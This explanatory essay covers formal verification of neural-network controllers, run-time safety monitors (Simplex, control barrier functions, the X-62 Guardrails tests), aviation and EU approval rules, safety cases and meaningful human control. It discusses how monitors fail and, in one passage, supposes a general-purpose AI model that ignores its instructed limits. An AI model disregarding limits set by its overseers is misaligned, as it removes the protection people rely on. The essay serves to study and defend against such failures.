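Many networks are built from units that add up their inputs and replace any negative result with zero. Engineers call this operation a ReLU. Suppose a tiny network turns a sensor error x, between −1 and 1, into a steering correction y, using two such units:

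p = max(0, x)
q = max(0, −x)
y = p + q

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so the method can't rule out y reaching 2, and the proof fails. But for any x, either p or q is zero. Splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x < 0 shows that y is at most 1 in each half, so the requirement holds.

Splitting gives an exact answer, but each extra unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification programs therefore combine the two methods, splitting only where the quick bounds are not good enough.

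Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early success. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, trained as a compact replacement for the lookup table in a version of ACAS X for drones. One property required that the network never report the drone clear of conflict when an intruder was directly ahead and flying towards it.

Since then, developers of such programs have compared them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had 8 teams, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The teams used standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, and had to fix their programs' settings before the organisers published the final problems. The networks in the competition have also grown. The drone networks have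 about 13,000 adjustable numbers each, and by 2022 the problems included an image classifier with about 138 million.

A network's size has little to do with how useful the proved property is. The drone networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a dangerous situation exactly. Nobody can write down a formula for all the camera pictures that contain a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove only that no small change to the pixel brightness in one particular picture changes the network's answer. The proof covers an astronomical number of variations on that picture, but it doesn't extend to new pictures the camera takes.

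A network can also meet its own requirement without keeping the vehicle safe. The drone network may correctly warn of an intruder but recommend a turn that comes too late. To rule this out, engineers have to verify the network together with a model of the aircraft's motion, over many steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), describes a partial example, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and some aspects of the complete control loop.

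Researchers can make such proofs manageable by separating finding them from checking them. In the braking example, anyone can check the condition d ≥ v²/(2b) with a little algebra, even if it took ingenuity to find. Researchers call a condition or formula of this kind a certificate. They can train a second neural network to search for one and then use a small, trusted program to check it. If the certificate is invalid, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the network that produced it.

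### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach from single controllers to AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. An AI system could then propose a plan or a controller, and a gatekeeper would put it into action only if the proof was valid.

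Critics object that nobody can model the world well enough. The braking car needed only a few numbers, but one wrong number was enough to cause a crash. An AI that runs a hospital or a company would affect people whose behaviour no equation describes. Even in robotics, Farrell and colleagues write that the problem of assuring autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They list unpredictable physical environments and black-box components among the features that are hard to model. In one of their cases, a robotic arm for capturing space debris appeared to meet some requirements in simulation, but experiments with the physical arm revealed gaps.

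Supporters of the proposal reply that a model only has to include what actually happens among the possibilities it allows, not predict it exactly. The ACAS X proof, for example, covers any climb at or above the minimum. A model can also represent uncertainty explicitly. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann wants models that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. She also proposes checking the model against observations while the system runs, so that people learn when the model no longer fits.

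This reply is sound, but the extra caution makes the car less useful. If it has to allow for ice, on which it may slow by only 1 m/s², it needs 206 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 42.8. It would be provably safe but of little use in a city. The more possibilities a model includes, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe, and for some problems, such as the more manoeuvrable intruder, no action can be proved safe. The approach is therefore most promising where the physics is well understood and people control much of the environment, as in a chemical reactor, and much less convincing for an AI that acts freely in the world.

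The specification may be a harder problem than the model. "Never closer than 100 feet" is easy to state, while "do no harm" is not. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over producing proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. This is Wiener's old worry about the purpose people put into a machine, and a proof cannot remove it, because even a perfect proof leaves out whatever the specification leaves out.

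### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. Dalrymple was its first director, and Nora Ammann succeeded him. ARIA originally wanted the programme to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

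The programme has changed course twice. In late 2025 it dropped a planned project to train specialised AI for producing models and proofs. The director said in ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected no team for it, because he expected ordinary AI models to soon gain many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million went instead to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

The second change affects fast control systems more directly. ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it will not go ahead with a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical applications, in which computers control physical equipment. The first-round projects continue. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. Ammann gives the speed of AI progress as one reason for the new direction, and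 also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Cybersecurity is an urgent problem, and proofs are easier to use there. A program runs on a machine designed to follow exact rules, so it can be modelled far more accurately than a wet road. Ammann still lists balancing the energy grid among the possible uses, but she warns that finding a direct proof that a neural network controller keeps the grid stable may be impractical. She considers learned certificates a promising alternative. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

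## Can a simple safety monitor limit a controller that nobody can verify?

Engineers can rarely prove that a large learned controller is safe, but they can often prove that a run-time monitor is, because it is a much simpler device that takes over before the controller does harm. The monitor's designers don't have to understand how the controller works. They only have to know when the process is getting too close to a limit. The protection fails if the monitor acts too late, relies on a false reading or has no safe state left to reach.

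### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s to make industrial control systems dependable while still allowing them to change (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while it was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

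A Simplex system has three parts:

1. an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe
2. a safety controller, which is simple enough to prove and may do no more than stop the machine
3. a monitor, also proved, which gives control to the safety controller when necessary

Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. For example, a fast sorting program may contain bugs, but it is easy to check whether its output is in order, and if it isn't, a slow, proven program can sort the list again. A reactor explosion can't be undone, so a control system must make its check while the safety controller can still prevent the harm.

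The monitor decides when to switch to the safety controller based on which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller, starting there, can keep the process within those limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres a second is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it cannot stop in time. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, engineers shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the process can move between two checks, and the monitor switches as soon as the process leaves this smaller region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes another test, which calculates what would happen if the advanced controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then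 on.

Neither rule depends on how the advanced controller works, so it can be a neural network, a program with known bugs or a person, and engineers can replace it without repeating the proof. But they have to prove that the safety controller and the monitor are correct, and the guarantee holds only if both run correctly.

Sometimes even the safety controller is too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, outlines the general idea. The system keeps calculating where the safety controller would take it, and can revert at any time to the last path it found to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues used this method to prevent collisions in simulated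 groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. However, the computer has to finish each calculation in time, and the calculated path is only as accurate as the model of the aircraft.

### When must the monitor close the valve?

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. Its inlet raises the level by 0.05 metres a second, and the inlet valve needs 20 seconds to close. An advanced controller manages the inflow, the safety controller can only close the valve, and the monitor reads the level once a second.

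Water keeps coming in while the valve closes. Counting full flow until it has closed completely, the level rises by another 20 × 0.05 = 1 metre. It can also rise by 0.05 metres between two checks. The monitor must therefore act at

10 − (20 × 0.05) − (1 × 0.05) = 8.95 m

If the level is 8.94 metres at one check, the monitor does nothing. A second later the level is 8.99 metres, the valve starts to close, and the water stops rising at no higher than 9.99 metres. With a limit of 9 metres, the monitor would do nothing at 8.99 metres, the level would be 9.04 metres at the next check, and the tank could overflow.

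If the gauge can read 0.1 metres low, a true level of 8.95 metres may appear as 8.85, so the monitor has to act at a reading of 8.85 metres.

| Change to the tank (gauge may read 0.1 m low) | Reading at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 8.85 m |
| The monitor checks only every 10 seconds | 8.40 m |
| A second pump doubles the inflow | 7.80 m |
| The valve needs 200 seconds to close | No level is low enough |

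These figures are conservative. If the flow falls evenly as the valve closes, the level rises by only 0.5 metres, and the monitor could wait until 9.35. But some valves let most of the flow through until they are nearly shut, and an engineer who doesn't know how this one behaves has to leave the extra half metre empty.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either lets the advanced controller run or replaces it. If the advanced controller keeps pushing towards the limit, the monitor may switch back and forth repeatedly, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) says can cause chatter and erratic motion. Designers can reduce this by returning control only once the process is well away from the limit, for example when the tank's level has dropped to 8 metres. A safety filter can also change an unsafe command just enough to make it safe.

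Many filters use a control barrier function, which is a formula h(x) that turns the state of the process, x, into a safety margin. The margin is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command u only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes if the machine carries out command u in state x, and γ is a positive number that engineers choose. The inequality lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all at h = 0. A margin that starts at h₀ is at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative. Of the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter usually picks the one closest to what the controller requested.

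For the tank, h is 10 metres minus the level, and it shrinks at the rate r at which the water rises. The inequality becomes

r ≤ γ × (10 − level)

With γ = 0.05 per second, the filter lets the level rise at the full 0.05 metres a second up to 9 metres, at half that rate at 9.5 metres and at a tenth of it at 9.9. A valve that closes evenly over 20 seconds is just fast enough to stay within these limits, if we ignore gauge errors and the time between checks. With γ = 0.1, full flow could continue up to 9.5 metres, but the valve would then have to close twice as fast as it can.

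The hard part is finding an h whose inequality the machine can always satisfy. For the braking car, we can take h = d − v²/(2b) from the proof, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate. A suitable h is much harder to find for aircraft, which have many more variables and tight limits on how fast they can turn or climb.

### Tests on a fighter and a robot

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided writing down a formula for an aircraft. Their filter, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin along the simulated path serves as h, provided that the aircraft can complete the turn. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

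command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The number β sets how early the filter acts. When βh is 3, the backup has about 5 percent of the control, and when βh is 0.7, it has about half. At the edge of the safe region, where h = 0, the backup has all of it.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in five flights in September 2024 and published the results in 2026. The pilot tried to break the limits that Guardrails enforced. In one test Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it also had to keep the aircraft out of a closed area. The researchers report that it succeeded in all 14 test scenarios, including one in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes.

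The aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits but exceeded its load limit of 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the command rather than the load, and the simplified model, which treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind, did not predict that the real aircraft would overshoot the command. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails sometimes intervened well before it had to.

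Fourteen successes are also a small sample. Even if the scenarios were typical of real use, the zero-failure formula would rule out only failure rates above about 19 percent. The filter supervised a human pilot, not an AI. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety technology.

The X-62 has since flown with safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler's US Air Force article, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes the April 2026 test programme, which also put another company's autonomous agent on the aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, but these belonged to a parallel programme that tested whether AI could use live infrared data to find a target. The tests show that engineers could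 install the safety rules on a fighter, but neither article reports how often the rules intervened, so we can't tell how well they work.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on a humanoid robot whose arms a person controlled through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two neighbouring safety switches in a laboratory without touching the other. Using a model built from images from the robot's head camera, the filter kept the robot's tool at least 5 centimetres from the surfaces it had to avoid. The robot completed 10 of 12 operations and never operated the wrong switch. In a simulated task with push buttons, all 9 attempts with the filter were safe and successful, compared with 5 of 9 without it.

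### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM has turned the Simplex idea into a procedure for designing uncrewed aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, covers any "complex function", such as a learned autopilot or software from a car, that its makers did not develop by accepted aerospace methods. Designers surround the function with components that must be developed by those methods: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function.

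The standard separates the boundary the aircraft must never cross from an earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. In the tank, these are 10 metres and 8.85 metres. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, just as the tank calculation includes the time between checks and the valve's closing time. They also have to make sure switching from one controller to the other doesn't jolt the aircraft dangerously.

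ASTM uses automatic ground collision avoidance as an example, with the pilot as the complex function. Her licence doesn't guarantee that she will stay conscious. The example is useful because a monitor does the same job whether a person or a neural network is flying.

A maker can update the complex function after approval with fewer changes to the approval, which suits learned controllers because developers often retrain them. The F3269 standard warns designers not to use a monitor as a substitute for good design of the complex function. It leaves the acceptable false-alarm rate and the required reliability of each component to the design of the particular aircraft, so an aircraft can follow the standard and still have a monitor that is too unreliable for another use.

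### What if no safe state is within reach?

A monitor can't help if the process is already beyond recovery when it takes over. If someone switches on the tank's monitor when the level is 9.7 metres and the inlet is fully open, the valve may not close in time to prevent an overflow. If the valve needs 200 seconds to close, even an empty tank would overflow at full flow. The owner has to fit a faster valve, limit the inflow or install an overflow pipe.

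The protection applies only in conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can still deal with it. F3269 therefore requires designers to identify those conditions and keep the aircraft within them. If a recovery function takes over but cannot keep the aircraft inside its boundary, the whole system has failed, even if each component worked as intended.

A state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe for another. Closing the inlet keeps the first tank from overflowing, but if water is still arriving from further up the plant, a second tank may overflow instead. A proof that the first tank won't overflow would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover the second tank.

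### Faulty sensors and needless interventions

If the tank's gauge sticks at 8 metres, the monitor will do nothing however high the water rises, because the calculation allowed for an error of 0.1 metres but not for a stuck gauge. If the advanced controller uses the same gauge, it will probably keep filling the tank. A second gauge of the same make could stick for the same reason. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different kinds of sensor or different algorithms to reduce such shared failures. For the tank, that might mean using both a float at the top and a pressure sensor at the bottom.

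Under F3269, the input manager should also compare readings with each other and with known physical behaviour. If the inlet is fully open and nothing is leaving the tank, the level should rise by 0.5 metres in ten seconds. A gauge that hasn't moved in that time is probably broken, and the monitor can close the valve without knowing the true level.

A safety monitor can do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. *RESCUE* (2026) measured whether a robot monitor's alarms were worth acting on. In one benchmark test, the monitor detected 88 percent of a learned robot controller's failures, but it also raised false alarms in 7.25 percent of the runs that would have succeeded anyway. Its interventions would have been worthwhile only if that rate had been 1.01 percent or lower. The break-even rate would be much higher at a reactor, where a missed failure would do far more harm than a spoiled robot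 task.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) explains that a safety filter can push a robot into behaviour unlike the demonstrations its controller learned from. The controller may then face a situation it wasn't trained to handle, even if the filter has prevented a collision. One solution is to slow the robot down while keeping it on its planned path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports that a filter of this kind had a 37 percent higher success rate than one using a control barrier function. Slowing down works for a robot arm near a person, but it can cause an aircraft to stall.

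### Can safe steps add up to harm?

Limiting actions one at a time does not limit their combined effect. MCAS stayed within its limit every time it moved the 737 MAX's stabiliser, and Alhazmi's action checker approved steps that together shut down the simulated plant.

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and the monitor blocks any command that would switch off both at once. The controller can still switch off one pump on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A monitor that checks the plant's state and requires at least one pump to be running would block Tuesday's command.

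A properly designed Simplex monitor checks the state in this way, so the safety controller can still recover after every permitted step, and no sequence of steps, however long, can break the limit. But this protection covers only the quantities in the model. In some of the Guardrails flights, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the filter enforced other limits. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

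Some rules depend on history as well as the current state. Liu and colleagues point out that electrical workers must follow an authorised sequence. They check a switch's nameplate and location, confirm that it is next in the sequence, operate it, and verify that it has moved. The robot's filter covers only the physical movement. If the operator selects the wrong switch as the target, the filter stops protecting that switch, and if she selects the right one too early, the filter lets the robot operate it. To catch these mistakes, engineers would need a second monitor that stores the authorised sequence and compares each selection with it.

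### Why shouldn't the controller judge its own limits?

An error that makes a controller choose a dangerous action can also make it rate that action as safe. Suppose a learned controller estimates the tank's level from camera images and mistakes a reflection for the surface. It estimates 8 metres when the level is really 9.5, so it opens the inlet valve. A monitor that uses the controller's estimate won't detect the problem, but one with its own gauge will close the valve.

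Errors shared by the controller and its monitor can greatly increase the accident rate. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, there is one accident in a million hours. But if half of the dangerous commands come from an error that the monitor shares, it cannot stop those, and the rate rises to about one accident in 2,000 hours.

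F3269 therefore does not let the monitor rely directly on unchecked data, and the switch accepts instructions only from the monitor. Nesti and colleagues apply a similar separation to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy. The neural network runs in one isolated part of a computer, while the monitor, the safety controller and the connections to sensors and motors run in another. If the network's output is dangerous or does not arrive in time, the safety controller takes over. They tested this design on a small rover and on an inverted pendulum, which falls over within moments if nothing balances it.

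The monitor can still use the controller's own assessment as a warning, switching to the safety controller early if a neural network reports uncertainty. But a report that everything is fine should never delay the switch, because a faulty controller may give the same report.

The same applies to general-purpose AI models that receive their limits as instructions. If such a model ran the tank, an instruction to stop filling at 8.85 metres would protect the tank only as long as the model followed it. A monitor with its own gauge and control of the valve would close the inlet even if the model did not follow the instruction. For tasks that have no measurable limit, such as a maximum water level, engineers must first turn the model's instructions into something a monitor can check, such as a list of the valves the model may open.

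## Who approves such systems, and in what sense do people stay in control?

Someone has to decide whether a machine's tests, proofs and monitors are good enough for it to start work. A government regulator decides for an airliner, while the owner of a chemical plant mostly makes the decision and inspectors check the evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, the company that sells a system will often approve it itself. If the machine acts within seconds, this decision is one of the few chances people have to control what it does.

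### Software levels for aircraft

No test can show in a reasonable time that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so regulators mainly check how carefully its developers worked. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft, and this sets the software's level.

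| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the program |
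| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the program |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program must sound a warning when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At Level C of DO-178C, one test with the aircraft low and the wheels up may run every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires three tests: the one that sounds the warning, one that changes only the height, and one that changes only the wheels. The standard doesn't assign a failure rate to any level, so meeting Level A is evidence of careful work but doesn't show how often the software will fail.

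The required level of evidence can also depend on what engineers expect the crew to do. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in ordinary flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would counter it. If such an assumption is wrong, the approval process can require too little evidence even when everyone follows it correctly.

### Can regulators approve a learned component?

Developers normally trace each piece of flight software back to a written requirement, but they can't do this for the trained weights in a neural network. Tests that run every line of code are also of little use, because the program that runs a network repeats the same few calculations. One input may run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next.

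Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked on this problem together since 2019. The first edition of their draft standard, described in the presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. The edition also goes no higher than Level C, so developers could not use it for a component whose failure might by itself destroy an aircraft. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Japanese distillation controller, is left to a later edition.

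The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. A study of how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

Existing guidance on aircraft systems may offer a way to use learned components in more critical roles. If two independent components must both fail before the aircraft is lost, developers may build one to Level A and the other to Level C. In principle, a learned autopilot at Level C could then fly the aircraft under a conventional monitor at Level A, provided that the monitor alone can prevent the loss.

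European regulators are also writing rules about the human role. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI into levels from 0 to 3 according to how it works with people. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests regulators ask whether people could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

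EASA's proposal of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, covers only AI that assists people or cooperates with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA has addressed systems that run with the human far away or absent only in a concept paper, released for comment in June 2026. European rules for learned systems that nobody can correct in time are therefore still at an early stage.

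The United States has no finished rules for learned components either. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the agency prefers to develop rules gradually from concrete cases. A final report on three years of US research, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

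### Who decides in industry?

In most factories and chemical plants, no regulator certifies each controller. The owner has to show that a shutdown function reaches its safety integrity level (SIL), and IEC 61508 calls for an assessor independent of the people who built the function. At the lower levels the assessor may be a colleague from outside the project, but at the highest it should be a separate organisation. The standard predates modern AI, and its software part advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A technical report on AI and functional safety, published by ISO and IEC in 2024, sets no requirements.

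Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the US and its Australian counterpart, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems, because they can invent plausible but false information. It also warns that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of a cascading failure, which is Perrow's concern about systems with no slack.

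CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But for the same reason, the person may not be able to help. Requiring an operator to approve each action may prevent a slow mistake, such as a bad change to next week's production plan. In a process with a 15-second margin, however, waiting for approval would leave the plant unprotected.

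CISA's other advice suits fast processes better. It recommends that owners set performance limits below which a plant returns to conventional automation, and plan how to bypass a failed AI system. An owner who follows this advice would use AI mainly for decisions that can wait and leave emergency shutdowns to simpler equipment. The advice is voluntary, though, and CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mostly concern office computing, not industrial equipment.

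Industry may already be cautious. Timo Lindfors of the technology supplier Advania told the Finnish trade magazine ETN that he knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval. He thinks companies will first give AI tasks whose effects they can contain. He also says the AI should present a plan for undoing each change before making it, which would limit it to reversible changes.

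### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act applies strict rules to "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list, although some of their controllers may fall under the Act through EU rules on products such as pressure equipment.

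The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would not cover the relays that disconnected Spanish power plants. A relay that used machine learning to do the same job could be classed as high-risk. A legislator worried mainly about speed might have defined the Act's scope differently, because a conventional relay can act just as quickly and irreversibly.

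The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before many of the duties were due to begin. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). For critical infrastructure, the provider (normally the company that develops the system) checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

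Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

### Can anyone intervene when harm takes seconds?

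Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use, but it requires an override and a stop button only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a learned system controlled the emergency shutdown of the reactor that heats by 2 °C a second, its provider could argue that people oversee it by testing it, reading its records, changing its limits and taking it out of service between emergencies. No provider of such a system could comply if Article 14 meant that a person must be able to correct each action before it does harm, because the operator has less than 15 seconds.

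That reading seems more workable, though no court has applied the duty because it has not yet taken effect. It means people can control whether and how the system operates, but not each action it takes. A provider would mislead its customers by presenting the stop button as protection against a fault that takes 15 seconds.

Stopping only the AI would not put the reactor in a safe state. The button would also have to start a conventional shutdown or hand over to another controller.

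Designers also must choose carefully which automatic actions a person can override. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor's automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 1,000, and that operators who have a cancel button wrongly cancel 1 genuine shutdown in 100. The reactor then goes unprotected about 11 of every 1,000 times it needs to shut down. A button that lets operators start a shutdown early adds no such risk, though it may cause needless stops. A plant can therefore let anyone stop the reactor but require a second person's permission, and a replacement safeguard, before anyone disables the shutdown system.

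*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. If radiation passes one limit, the robot slows down, and if radiation passes a higher limit, the robot stops and waits for rescue. In both modes it ignores its operator's instructions, so that the operator cannot override the protection by mistake. This makes sense if stopping is safe, but it could trap the robot in a bad place if the radiation sensor is wrong.

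### What is a safety case?

Whoever approves a machine needs some way to judge whether its tests, proofs and monitors together support the claim that it is safe. A safety case is an argument that the machine is safe, with evidence for each step. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The regulator must accept a platform's safety case before the platform can operate.

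In the water tank example, the tank overflows at 10 metres, a learned controller manages the inflow, and a monitor closes the inlet valve at a reading of 8.85 metres. The main claim is that the tank will not overflow, whatever the learned controller does. This claim depends on four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The valve closes within 20 seconds | A monthly timed test | A test takes longer |
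| The level rises by at most 0.05 metres a second | The pump's maximum flow and the width of the tank | The owner changes the pump |
| The monitor's gauge reads at most 0.1 metres low | Regular checks against a measured level | A check finds a larger error |
| The controller cannot interfere with the monitor, its gauge or the closing of the valve | An inspection of the wiring and software | An update adds a new connection |

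Suppose a test shows that the worn valve now needs 26 seconds to close. In the worst case the water would reach 10.3 metres, so the main claim is false, even though nothing has overflowed yet. The owner has to repair the valve or lower the monitor's limit to 8.55 metres.

Retraining the learned controller is less of a problem. None of the evidence is about how it makes decisions, so the four claims still hold after an update that adds no new connections. A case that relied on the old version's operating record would need new evidence.

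Abeywickrama and colleagues propose using software to help keep a safety case current. Monitors would compare its assumptions with what happens in operation and reopen a claim when an assumption fails. After an update, an analysis would mark each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, and engineers would repeat the proofs, simulations or reviews needed for the doubtful claims. So far the researchers have built only the part used during design. They cite a survey that found maintaining safety cases is still largely manual, costly and prone to error.

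A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a decision already made. A British air force Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, soon after contractors had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, in part because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An approver therefore needs to look for ways the claims could be false, and must have the authority to refuse approval.

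### Do people keep control by setting the limits?

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give an account of control that does not depend on a person intervening at the last moment. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act or hold back, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The reactor's shutdown system tracks its owner's reasons if it acts when a runaway reaction is starting but not when a technician warms a sensor to test it. The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise that she may be morally responsible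 for what it does.

Nobody has to watch the machine under these conditions. A person who presses "approve" whenever a light comes on may have less control than the engineer who chose the shutdown limit a year earlier. The engineer knew why the limit was there, had time to test it and could have refused to approve it.

However, the conditions are hard to check. Tracking depends on how the machine would behave in situations that may not have arisen yet, so checking it raises the same difficulties as testing and proof. People's reasons also conflict. A plant's owner may want fewer needless shutdowns, while its neighbours would accept many of them to avoid one explosion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not specify whose reasons should prevail, so someone has to decide, ideally with the neighbours' interests represented.

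People who set limits beforehand also can't foresee every situation. A limit on the tank's water level works no matter why the water rises, but few limits apply so generally when a machine has a broader task, such as driving through a city. The designers of such a machine need to restrict where and when it may operate, and revise those restrictions as they learn from incidents.

### The moral crumple zone

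In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447. She says public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' mistakes and gave too little weight to the systems that had confused them.

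A duty to keep a human in the loop can make this worse. If a company assigns an operator to a machine that she cannot stop in time, she adds no protection, but investigators will find that she was formally in charge. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had the knowledge, time and authority to act differently.

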